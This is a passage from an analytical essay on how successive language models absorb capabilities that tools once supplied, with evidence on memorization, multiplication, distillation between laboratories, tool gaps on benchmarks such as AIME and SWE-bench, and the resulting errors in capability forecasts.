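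Under good conditions, the database would fit in a fairly small model, but the repetition needed to learn it is a bigger obstacle. Each biography takes roughly 70 tokens, so presenting 100 million of them 1,000 times takes seven trillion tokens, as much text as the eight-billion-parameter models in the Code World Model comparison were trained on in total. Search traces are unlikely to repeat most facts nearly that often, and developers usually mask the passages that contain them. A model trained on search traces is therefore unlikely to absorb much of the search engine's index.

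Random biographies are a hard case because they lack the patterns that real facts often follow. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in seven billion parameters. The figure is rough because they base it on an estimate of 20.5 billion words of text.

*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general limit. The number of parameters a model needs to answer from memory grows at least in proportion to the number of facts, but a model of fixed size that can query a database can answer from one of any size. The theorem doesn't establish that the facts people need exceed what a large model can hold.

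In a talk on this work, Odonnat (2026) presented experiments with small models whose results fit the theorem. The size a model needed to recall 95% of the facts from memory grew linearly with the number of facts. For models that could query a database, the required size levelled off. Facts that depended on one another also took less space than independent ones.

When the models that could query a database were trained on few facts, they failed on new databases, apparently because they had memorized the old answers. With more facts to learn, they switched to writing general queries. A model may therefore memorize a small enough set of facts in its weights even when it has a tool, while a large set may push it to use the tool.

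Some developers try to prevent this absorption. *KARLA* (2026), which proposes a way to connect models to a knowledge base, describes earlier models whose developers masked retrieved facts throughout pre-training so that the models would learn to look facts up instead of memorizing them.

### Why multiplication is hard to learn

Multiplication needs hardly any storage. A model that memorized the products of all 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers as unrelated facts would need about a billion parameters at 2 bits each. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) reports that a network can multiply with 321 parameters. The network arranges the products of individual digits in a grid and repeats a small local update. The grid already builds in much of long multiplication, so the result is evidence that little remains to learn once the layout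 is right. A language model reads the digits in a line and has to learn that layout.

Bai and colleagues worked out why their small models failed to find it. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, and call them a₀, a₁ and so on for one factor and b₀, b₁ and so on for the other. Digit k of the product, cₖ, comes from a running sum:

sum k = (all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from sum k − 1

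cₖ = last digit of sum k, and the remaining digits carry over

In 4,327 × 6,581, the last digit of the answer comes from 7 × 1 alone. The thousands digit comes from 7×6 + 2×5 + 3×8 + 4×1 = 80, plus a carry of 5, which makes 85, so the model should write 5 and carry 8. That sum uses all eight digits of the two factors, and the carry of 5 depends on other products of the same digits.

When Bai and colleagues trained a model directly on products, it soon learned the first digit and the last two, and later the third from the right. It never learned the four digits in between. About 81% of its individual digits were right but almost none of its full products were, so per-digit accuracy makes the model look much closer to multiplying than it is.

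The researchers then trained the model to also predict the running sum at each digit, such as the 85 above. With this added target, the two-layer model got 99% of products right without seeing any written-out steps. Calculator traces don't include the running sums, and a model would probably learn far more from a tool that also returned them.

Bai and colleagues traced how the weights compute the answer in the model trained on steps that were gradually removed. The first layer combines pairs of digits and stores the results at earlier positions in the text. The second layer collects the results needed for each digit of the answer.

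Bai and colleagues argue that larger models don't solve the problem, because a twelve-layer model failed in the same way. But they also cite an earlier study in which a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters reached 95%, so their conclusion seems safe only for small models. For numbers of limited length, the obstacle to absorbing multiplication is the training signal, not a fixed limit of the weights. Longer numbers need more steps, which a model may have to write out. The chess networks had a similar difficulty finding long checkmates in a single pass.

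### Facts that change and actions on the world

*OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) gives three weaknesses of language models as reasons to give them tools. Their knowledge is fixed after training, they can't act in the real world, and they are often unreliable at simple skills such as addition. Better training can fix the third weakness but not the first two.

A model's weights stop changing when training ends. Developers can retrain the model on a new rail timetable, but the next cancellation makes the weights out of date again, whereas correcting a database takes seconds. A model that has absorbed the old timetable might do worse than one that never learned it, if it answers from memory instead of looking up the change.

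Actions are a simpler case. A model may predict perfectly what a computer would print after deleting a file, but the prediction doesn't delete the file. A file system also provides writable memory, and Lin and Xu point out that some algorithms need more of it than fits in a model's context. With files, the model can save intermediate results and read back only the part it needs, instead of keeping everything in its context.

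A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules. A model could learn to apply those rules well, since they are fixed and the proof is in its input. But a model that misunderstands a rule may make the same mistake when writing a proof and when checking it. The checker is useful partly because it doesn't share the model's mistakes, and training can't put that independence into the model's weights.

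The table lists six tools in rough order from most to least absorbable. The order is a judgment based on the evidence above and could change with the task.

| Tool | What a model could absorb | What stays outside the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calculator | Arithmetic on numbers of limited length, either directly or in written steps | Calculations too long for the token budget |
| Proof checker | The rules of the logic, and skill at spotting invalid steps | An independent check on the model's own work |
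| Code interpreter | The effects of short programs | Very long computations, measured running times and data the program reads from elsewhere |
| Zoom | Where to look, and how to read small details that survive shrinking | Details missing from the image the model receives |
| Search engine | Stable facts that training repeats often enough, and how to break a question into parts | Recent changes, and rare facts that training seldom repeats |
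| File system | How commands behave, and the contents of files that fit in the context | Real changes to files, the current contents of files the model hasn't read, and storage beyond the context |

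## How the line between elicited and supplied moves across model generations

A calculator's help is among the easiest to absorb, so a model that needs one to multiply may have a successor that multiplies alone. The same calculator would then have supplied multiplication to the old model but could at most elicit it from the new one. The argument for this shift has four steps:

1. A tool supplies a skill to one generation of a model.
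2. Developers train the next generation on traces of that tool use.
3. The next generation has the skill without the tool.
4. The tool therefore elicits from the new model what it supplied to the old one.

### How well the argument holds

A tool that supplied a skill to an old model elicits that skill from a new one only if the new model has the skill but is still unreliable without the tool. Suppose the old model never gets an eight-digit product right without a calculator, while the new one gets any given product right in about 60 of 100 attempts. The calculator now elicits multiplication, because it makes the new model reliable at something it could already do. If a later model gets every product right on its own, the calculator no longer elicits anything and only saves tokens.

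A score of 60% could also mean that the new model always solves the same 60 problems and never solves the other 40. The calculator would then still supply the answers to those 40. The set of questions on which a tool supplies the answer therefore changes between generations, and one tool can supply some answers and elicit others.

It is easy to misjudge whether a tool supplied a skill. GPT-5 can already multiply when it can write out the steps, so anyone who compared GPT-5 at minimal reasoning with a successor that reasons at length would wrongly think the line between elicited and supplied had moved.

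This argument's conclusion doesn't depend on the new model having learned the skill from tool traces, since a calculator stops supplying multiplication to any model that can multiply. But the cause matters to anyone deciding whether to train on more traces, and the evidence on it is mixed. Having a tool during reinforcement learning usually made little difference to tool-free accuracy, while SpatialCLI's training on text that spelled out the tools' results made a large difference.

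One reply to the argument is that the distinction is as sharp as ever for any single checkpoint. Let p(x, B) be the probability that a checkpoint solves question x without tools when it may write up to B tokens, and choose a threshold ε. If the model succeeds with the tool, then the tool

- elicits the answer when p(x, B) ≥ ε, and
- supplies it when p(x, B) < ε.

p(x, B) is fixed for a given checkpoint and changes between generations because the weights change. Ma and colleagues' tool gap also compares scores from a single checkpoint. They caution that the tool-free score is a practical reference and may not isolate ability that is independent of the tool.

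The reply is correct, but the line is sharp only once someone has chosen the token budget B and the minimum success rate ε. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the skill counts as supplied when ε is 1% and as elicited when ε is 0.01%. The claim "a calculator supplies multiplication" is therefore incomplete without the checkpoint, the length of the numbers, the token budget and the minimum success rate.

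### How tool traces reach the next model

Developers can add tool results during mid-training, a late stage of general training on selected data before fine-tuning. Code World Model improved greatly from mid-training on execution records, which is strong evidence that a tool's results can teach a model part of the tool's skill. However, those records came from running programs directly, not from an earlier model's tool use, so the result supports only part of the argument.

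A tool can also influence training text by checking it. A model writes several solutions to a programming problem, an interpreter runs tests on them, and the developers train the next model on those that pass. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls synthetic data (training text written by models) arguably researchers' most useful method for improving models day to day. Its author worked on Olmo 3, whose developers used millions of GPU hours to make such data.

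If a model writes solutions without tools and an interpreter only checks them, the next model can learn from the correct ones only what the first could already write. Suppose 3 of the first model's 100 solutions to a problem are correct. The interpreter picks out those 3, and the next model learns to write solutions like them more often. This makes an unreliable skill more reliable, but it doesn't add a skill the first model lacked. For the tool to supply a new skill, its results have to shape the solutions themselves, as they do when the model can call the tool while solving the problem.

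In ordinary use, models that call tools while reasoning produce traces that include both. According to OpenAI (2025), o3 and o4-mini search the web, run Python and crop images as part of their chains of thought. Developers also reuse their models' output. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that leading laboratories routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Interconnects suggests that a Claude Sonnet model once overtook the larger Opus largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus checkpoints.

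The Qwen models aren't a complete example of the route either. Qwen2.5-Math was trained partly on text from its predecessor, but that predecessor was fine-tuned without tools. Qwen3-VL learned to zoom before its release, but not necessarily from an older model's traces.

### One laboratory's outputs in another's model

The next generation of models can also come from a different company. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training material from its Claude models.

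| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding with tools, and coordinating several tools |

Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If so, one company's new model can become a source of training material for another's within a day of its release.

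A student model's training targets affect what it can learn. When a customer connects Claude to tools, the customer's software typically runs them, so a laboratory can record Claude's calls together with the real results. If it then excludes those results from the targets, the student mainly learns when and how to call tools.

Anthropic also says that DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers, and that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Such text is closer to the rewritten traces that helped models absorb tool skills, because it adds intermediate steps to a result.

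None of the three laboratories had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. In response to the accusation, Interconnects considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. It estimates that the other two laboratories collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could meaningfully improve a model. Olmo 3's main fine-tuning set, by comparison, had about 20 billion. But Interconnects doubts that distillation was crucial, because outputs from a strong teacher sometimes make a student worse, and because large-scale reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts, which nobody can copy from another model.

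The accusations grew over the following months. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports Anthropic's claim that operators affiliated with Alibaba generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In July the White House accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* adds that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of answers. This is consistent with training on Claude's outputs, but K3 could also have picked up the name from Claude's answers on public web pages.

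*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers said the claim lacked evidence, and that some credited the model's technical innovations. A Chinese Ministry of Commerce spokesperson also said the accusations lacked evidence, and added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The spokesperson said the accusers ignored the short interval between American and Chinese releases. That interval is weak evidence for or against distillation if a laboratory can switch to a new teacher model in a day.

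Anthropic made a more specific claim in September. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that Anthropic accuses Moonshot of sending nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and believes Moonshot trained on the responses. Moonshot declined to comment.

Anthropic's evidence consists of account records, network addresses and request metadata. It can show who collected Claude's outputs, but not how much a student model gained from them. Measuring that gain would require comparing the student with one trained without those outputs.

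### Scores with and without tools

If newer models absorb what tools once supplied, their scores without tools should approach those earlier models reached with tools. Two widely used tests leave very different amounts of room for this. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of expert-level questions from many subjects. The table adds three cases from earlier sections and gives scores in per cent. Where it lists only a tool-free score, the gap is the difference between that score and 100, which is the most any tool could add.

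| Model | Test | Tool | Without it | With it | Tool gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | Humanity's Last Exam | Python and web browsing | 14.3 | 17.7 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | AIME 2025 | Python | 94.6 | At most 100 | At most 5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Products of numbers with up to nine digits | Calculator | 100 | At most 100 | At most 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | Small details in images | Zoom | 48.4 | 42.2 | −6.2 |
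| Qwen3-VL (8B) | Small details in images | Zoom | 53.0 | 61.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | SpatialCLI-Bench | Four vision tools | 40.9 | 79.8 | 38.9 |

On AIME, a newer model without tools has nearly caught up with older models that had them. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*, published in April 2025, gives scores of 98.4% for o3 and 99.5% for o4-mini when they could run Python. Four months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* gave 94.6% for GPT-5 without tools, about one problem behind o3. OpenAI warns against comparing the Python scores with those of models that have no tools, because a computer makes the exam easier. That is a sensible warning for anyone ranking models, but the comparison is useful here because it shows how closely a newer model can match the help that Python gave its predecessors.

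The gap also appears to have closed for multiplication of moderately long numbers, at least in the informal test of GPT-5.5. It remained wide in spatial reasoning. Qwen3.5, which is much larger and more recent than most models in the table, gains 39 points from vision tools on SpatialCLI-Bench, compared with 31 for the untrained eight-billion-parameter model.

Even with Python and a browser, o4-mini failed more than 80% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, so its small gain from tools isn't a sign that it had absorbed what they provide. A small gain at a low score can mean that the tools don't help much with the hard part of a question, or that the model uses them badly.

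*Tool-to-Self* reports scores for three image models: Qwen2.5-VL, its successor Qwen3-VL, and Mini-o3, the version of Qwen2.5-VL that learned to zoom.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL, no tools | Mini-o3, with zoom | Qwen3-VL (8B), no tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HR-Bench 4K (small details) | 72.5 | 75.5 | 76.2 |
| V* (small details) | 78.5 | 88.2 | 82.2 |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 69.7 | 78.9 | 72.7 |
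| HR-Bench 8K (small details) | 68.5 | 68.5 | 72.4 |

On HR-Bench 4K, the successor without tools did slightly better than the older model with training and a zoom tool. On V* and OCRBench, it recovered only about a third of the older model's gain. On HR-Bench 8K, the older model had gained nothing from zooming, so there was no gain to recover.

On Ma and colleagues' six tests, the zoom tool helped Qwen3-VL more than it helped the older Qwen2.5-VL. The newer model's accuracy was 4.6 points higher without the tool and 19 points higher with it. Experience with zooming is one likely reason, though the two models differ in many other ways.

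### Other reasons a gap can close

The gap between a model's scores with and without a tool has to shrink when the model gets few questions wrong on its own. Suppose a model scores 60% alone and 95% with a tool, and its successor scores 95% and 99%. The gap falls from 35 points to 4, but the tool still fixes nearly the same share of the model's errors, about 88% for the old model (35 of 40) and 80% for the new one (4 of 5). GPT-5's score on AIME leaves about one and a half problems for a tool to fix, so even a perfect tool would look unimportant. GPT-5 Pro scores 100% with Python, according to The Day After AI's *OpenAI GPT-5 Pro Scores 100% on AIME 2025 Math Exam*.

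Saturation explains the small gap but not the rise in the tool-free score. That score may have risen because the problems leaked into the training text. People discuss AIME problems and solutions online soon after each exam, and a model that has memorized an answer doesn't need Python to find it. A leak therefore tends to raise the tool-free score more than the score with tools, so its effect looks much like absorption. Testing models on new problems, or old ones with changed numbers, would help to detect a leak.

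The successor may also write more. A model that spends 30,000 tokens on a problem can do calculations in text that an earlier model left to Python. OpenAI trains its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, which could make their written reasoning longer and better without any tool. Giving both generations the same token budget would separate the effect of writing more from a gain in what the model can do within a given length.

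Better pre-training is harder to rule out. A new generation is usually trained on more or cleaner text, with a changed design and sometimes more parameters, and each of these can improve arithmetic or vision. A stronger teacher can do the same. The public scores of successive models can therefore establish that the line moved, but not whether tool traces were the cause. The direct test is to train the successor twice, once with the earlier model's tool traces and once with an equal amount of tool-free text on the same problems. This would be extremely expensive for a frontier model, so the best evidence comes from much smaller runs.

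### Testing for new capability with repeated attempts

Repeated sampling offers a way to check whether a model has gained a capability or only become more reliable. Pass@k is the probability of solving a problem at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 5% to 50%. Given 100 independent attempts, the original model has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once, so the two models are then practically equal. In this case, training has brought out a skill the model already had. If the original model stays behind however many attempts it gets, the trained model is more likely to have gained a new skill.

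Cui and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that *Tool-to-Self* does more than elicit existing abilities. They compared their trained model with the original Qwen2.5-VL on three tests, with up to 256 attempts per question. The trained model was ahead throughout, and its lead on MathVision, a set of math problems with images, grew with the number of attempts. This matters because training often makes a model's attempts more alike, which lowers pass@k when k is large.

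But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. The trained model had also practised on thousands of questions and learned from traces arranged by a 235-billion-parameter model, and either could have added new ability. The researchers had a better control, a model trained without tools from the same cold-start checkpoint, but left it out of the pass@k comparison. The invented scores below, for three models all working without tools, show what that control could add to the comparison.

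| Model | One attempt | 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 40 | 70 |
| Trained without the tool | 55 | 78 |
| Trained with the tool | 58 | 80 |

The tool-trained model leads the original by 10 points at 256 attempts. The matched model accounts for 8 of those points, so the tool added at most 2.

Lucky guesses are another problem. MME, one of the three tests, consists of yes-or-no questions, and a model that guesses at random will answer each one correctly at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time. Many MathVision questions are multiple-choice. On questions like these, a lead over the original model at 256 attempts may mean that the original gives the same wrong answer every time, not that it lacks the skill.

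Even many attempts can miss a rare ability. A model that solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts has only a 23% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. It would have the same chance if it picked at random from the 1,000 answers that AIME allows, so a correct final answer alone does not distinguish a rare skill from a guess. Checking the working helps, because a lucky guess seldom comes with a correct derivation.

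The most useful comparison of successive generations would retest the older model on the questions that the new model solves alone, giving it many tool-free attempts with the same token budget. If the older model sometimes solves a question with sound reasoning, that question was already within its reach. The questions it solves with the tool but never alone are the best candidates for a capability that the tool once supplied.

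### When a tools-off score is too low

A model trained with a tool may score below its actual skill when tested without it. It may have learned to stop calculating where the tool would take over, so switching the tool off interrupts a method that worked. The Countdown model that kept writing calls to a missing calculator is an extreme case.

Testing models without tools could distort a comparison between generations. If the older model had little experience with tools and the newer one used them throughout its training, only the newer one has to work without something it usually relies on. The newer model could then score lower despite being better at arithmetic.

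*Tool-to-Self* suggests that the loss can be small when training has prepared the model for it. Its model lost only about a point without the tools and their instructions, although it still wrote requests for the tools, apparently to state what it needed to find in the image. Cui and colleagues report that keeping the instructions avoids this loss. They also propose a short period of tool-free training as a possible remedy, but leave it for future work.

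Ma and colleagues found that, for other models, instructions about a missing tool lower accuracy. A fair test should therefore try prompts with and without these instructions, and use a separate set of questions to choose between them. It should also allow enough tokens for the model to work through what the tool did, since long multiplication takes far more text than a calculator call.

Researchers could go further by training the tool-trained model for a few dozen steps without tools, and giving the same training to a matched model that never had tools. The practice questions should reward working unaided without teaching the skill being tested. For multiplication, they could be word problems with small numbers. The scores here are invented.

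| Model | Eight-digit products before practice | After practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with a calculator | 35 | 58 |
| Never had a calculator | 50 | 52 |

Before the practice, training with the calculator appears to have lowered the model's score by 15 points. Afterwards the tool-trained model is 6 points ahead. A few word problems with small numbers could hardly have taught it eight-digit multiplication, so most of its 23-point rise would have to come from ability it already had but habitually didn't use. If its score had stayed near 35, a real lack of skill would be the more likely explanation.

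The rebound in Helm and Gurevych's muffin test suggests such a recovery, but their model may have relearned the skill from the new questions. Testing after every few training steps would help distinguish the two, because a hidden skill should return almost at once, while relearning should take about as long as the matched model takes to learn the skill.

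## What absorption does to capability forecasts

Absorption can cause large errors when forecasters predict a future model's performance with tools by extending the trend of models working alone and adding a fixed bonus for the tools. Once a new model has learned part of what a tool used to supply, the trend already includes that part, so adding the old bonus counts it twice.

### How forecasters treat tools

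*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates the size of such a bonus in terms of training compute. If a model trained with compute C does as well with a tool as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. Toolformer, for instance, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. On translation, the tools brought no significant gain.

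Davidson and colleagues did not extrapolate these gains to larger models, because a tool's value may rise or fall with scale. They called for controlled experiments instead. Adding their figures to a later trend therefore assumes, without support from their work, that the gains carry over to larger models.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used a two-step method:

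z = c · (release date) + d

y = σ(e · z + f)

The variable z is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, and y is the model's success rate on a benchmark. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and the researchers fit c, d, e and f to past results. In a test on 38 older models, the method's typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when predicting scores directly from release dates.

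The study then forecast how well models with tools would fix software bugs on SWE-bench Verified. One curve used only results from a simple harness with two command shells and a file editor, and the other also included the best public results from more elaborate harnesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from about 33% with the simple harness to 62.2% with the best public one.

Fitting two curves is better than adding a constant bonus because the gap between the curves can change over time. But the second step assumes that the relation between Elo and benchmark scores will hold for later models. Training on tool traces could change that relation by making a model much better at agentic tasks but only slightly better at conversation.

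### A toy model

Suppose we score models on a scale without a ceiling. The first generation scores 30 alone and 50 with tools. Each new generation gains 5 points from ordinary progress and absorbs half of the previous tool gap:

next score alone = score alone + 5 + gap / 2

next gap = gap / 2

| Generation | Alone | With tools | Tool gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | 45 | 55 | 10 |
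| 3 | 55 | 60 | 5 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 65 | 2.5 |

At generation 2, a forecaster sees that models working alone have gained 15 points. Extending that trend gives 60 for generation 3, and adding the original tool bonus of 20 gives 80. The actual score with tools is 60. The error of 20 points has three parts:

- **Double counting (10 points).** Generation 2 has already absorbed half of the 20-point bonus, so its score of 45 includes 10 points that the forecaster adds again.
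- **Mistaking absorption for ordinary progress (5 points).** The gain of 15 included 10 absorbed points. Only 10 points of the tool gap remain, so the next generation absorbs 5 and gains 10 in total.
- **Treating the remaining bonus as constant (5 points).** The gap falls from 10 to 5 between generations 2 and 3.

Measuring the gap again at generation 2 would remove only the double counting, and the forecast would still be 10 points too high.

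Absorption can also distort estimates of what more compute buys. Suppose each generation of models uses ten times as much training compute as the last and scores 15 points higher, but only 5 of those points come from compute and the other 10 come from skills absorbed from tools. A forecaster who attributes all 15 points to compute would estimate that a tool that adds 20 points gives the same gain as 10^(20/15), or about 22, times the compute. The correct figure is 10^(20/5), or 10,000, times. The estimate is too low because the models used for comparison have already absorbed part of what the tool supplies.

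Davidson and colleagues' definition avoids this problem by assuming that the extra compute goes into general pre-training. The definition is harder to apply now if developers also train their larger models on tool traces.

### When new tools keep arriving

Now suppose each generation after the first also gets a new tool worth b points. The forecast at generation 2 is still 80, because the forecaster uses only the tool-free scores and the original bonus, but the outcome depends on b.

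| Value of each new tool | Generation 3 alone | Generation 3 with tools | Forecast minus outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 55 | 60 | +20 |
| 5 | 57.5 | 70 | +10 |
| 10 | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| 15 | 62.5 | 90 | −10 |

When each new tool adds 10 points, the simple method is exactly right. New tools widen the gap by as much as absorption narrows it, so the gap stays at 20 points and the tool-free score keeps rising by 15. A forecaster may therefore have a good record but misunderstand why the forecasts were right, and they will start to fail if the supply of useful tools changes.

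If each generation absorbs a share α of the gap instead of half, the forecast is too high by 40α − 2b points. With no new tools, absorbing 10% of the gap makes the forecast 4 points too high. The earlier evidence suggests that α is small for ordinary reinforcement learning with a tool and much larger for training on text that spells out the tool's results.

The model also assumes that a tool is worth no more to a better model, which suits a calculator but not a tree search.

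### Forecasting the whole system

One response is that none of this matters, because people use models together with their tools. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) similarly recommends comparing models under the settings that the company's own products use.

The toy model partly supports this view. Scores with tools rise by 5 + b each generation, whatever α is, because absorption only moves points from the tool gap to the tool-free score. A forecaster who extends the scores with tools (50, 55) correctly gets 60. With new tools worth 10 points each, the same method correctly gives 80.

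But scores with tools don't show how much of each gain came from new tools. If those 10-point tools stop arriving after generation 2, generation 3 scores 70 instead of 80. A forecaster who knew that a new tool had produced two thirds of the last gain could at least have asked whether another was coming.

The split also matters when a developer withholds a tool as a safety measure. Doing so would lower the system's score from 50 to 30 at generation 1, but only from 60 to 55 at generation 3. Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer, in which developers introduce protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level, in case later enhancements make it more capable. If the buffer is based on what a tool added to an old model, it may be larger than that tool requires on a new model, yet too small to cover a tool that nobody has built yet.

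### How the SWE-bench forecast turned out

Results are now available to compare with Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for January 2026. Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 76.8%, when current models were run with the same simple harness. *SWE-bench Verified*, a table of published scores from There's AI For That, lists the developer's reported score of 80.9% for the same model in November 2025.

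| Conditions | Forecast for January 2026 | Result for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple harness | 54 | 76.8 |
| Best public result | 87 | 80.9 |
| Difference | 33 | 4.1 |

The score with a simple harness was much higher than forecast and the best score was somewhat lower, so the gap between them nearly closed, as it would if models had absorbed skills that harnesses once supplied. Pimpale and colleagues note that the best harnesses often included separate prompts for isolating a bug, writing tests and trying again. These prompts are the kind of written advice that models absorbed fairly easily in the experiments with skill files.

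Absorption can explain why the simple-harness forecast was too low and the toy forecast too high. A tool-free forecast will be too low if absorption begins after the forecaster has fitted the trend. For example, a forecaster who knew only about the ordinary gain of 5 points would have predicted 35 for generation 2 without tools, 10 points below the real score. A forecast with tools will be too high if the forecaster fits a trend that already includes absorption and then adds the old tool bonus.

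Other explanations are at least as likely. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their method did not account for models that use more computation to reason before answering, and the February run used a high reasoning setting for Opus 4.5. The run also used a different harness from the one the forecast was based on, and the developer's own harness may not have been elaborate. The fixes come from public repositories, so models may have seen some of them in training.

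The forecast curve for simple harnesses did not reach 90% until January 2028. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with a simple harness by 1 September 2026, at least 16 months ahead of the forecast. By then, so few problems were left to solve that the benchmark could no longer show much of a gap between harnesses.

Results on harder tests are mixed. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, compares a harness that offers only a command line with Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness. Codex added 25 points to GPT-5's score but only about 4 to the later GPT-5.4's. It added 12 points for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and 15 for the smaller GPT-5.4 nano. GPT-5.4 may have absorbed what Codex supplied to GPT-5, or it may be strong enough to manage with less help.

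*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found no tendency for stronger models to depend less on the harness, contrary to Starace's prediction. The study tested five models with three harnesses on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. On the harder tasks, the choice of harness changed the score of Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, by up to 28 points.

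That figure leaves out attempts affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest harness also had different web tools from the other two, which may explain part of the difference. The study compares models from roughly the same period, so it can't show whether a gap closes from one generation to the next. It is still good evidence against assuming that capable models no longer need a good harness.

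### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The agents use tools throughout, so METR measures only the "with tools" column of the toy model. Its trend therefore can't show absorption, because time horizons could rise whether models absorb every skill or none.

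The choice of harness could also affect the measurements. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's general harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. When the results were repeatedly resampled, Claude Code beat METR's harness in 50.7% of the samples for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat it in 14.5% for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

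In the Center for AI Safety's test, GPT-5 scored 25 points higher with Codex than with a bare command line. METR instead compared Codex with Triframe, a harness in which copies of the model give advice, propose several actions and rate them before one is carried out. The two results seem to conflict, possibly because a specialized harness improves a lot on a bare command line but not on a good general harness.

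METR's result is reassuring about its own trend, at least for these two models, but it doesn't measure a tool gap because both harnesses in each comparison gave the model tools. METR did not test either model without them.

Changing the tasks can also change the estimated trend. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a larger set of tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The new estimate is within the old one's range of uncertainty. But a forecaster who saw only the faster trend might look for the cause in the models' training, when at least part of the change came from the new tasks.

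### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. It uses the scores of models that have taken several benchmarks to estimate how difficult each one is, which lets it compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI's *FAQ* likens the index to an IQ test and treats a change in the index's slope as a sign that progress is speeding up or slowing down.

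Some of these benchmarks allow tools. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, including METR's time horizons, Terminal-Bench and OSWorld, which test agents. It also lists question sets such as MMLU, TriviaQA and GSM8K, which developers normally run without tools. The list doesn't state the tool rules for each benchmark, so readers can't use it alone to divide the index into scores with and without tools. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* does say which tools models get on that benchmark. They have a command line, a text editor and a tool for applying changes to files.

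The mix of benchmarks is also changing. Epoch AI's *Overview*, from earlier in 2026, describes an index of 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports several additions to the benchmarks Epoch tracks. Many of the additions cover agents, cybersecurity or long coding projects, but only some feed into the index.

The toy model shows how this could affect the slope. Suppose an index uses tool-free tests up to generation 2 and then switches to tests with tools, with the two scales aligned at that point. Its values would be 30, 45 and 50. Growth would appear to slow from 15 points per generation to 5, even though scores with tools rose by 5 each generation and tool-free scores still rose by 10 in the last one. The real index blends many tests, so the effect would be smaller and more gradual. New tools could also make the slope steeper.

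Better harnesses can raise scores within a single benchmark too. Epoch upgraded its SWE-bench Verified harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, and scores improved significantly. It retested important models and by default shows only results from the new version. This is the right way to keep readers from mistaking the upgrade for progress from one model to the next.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

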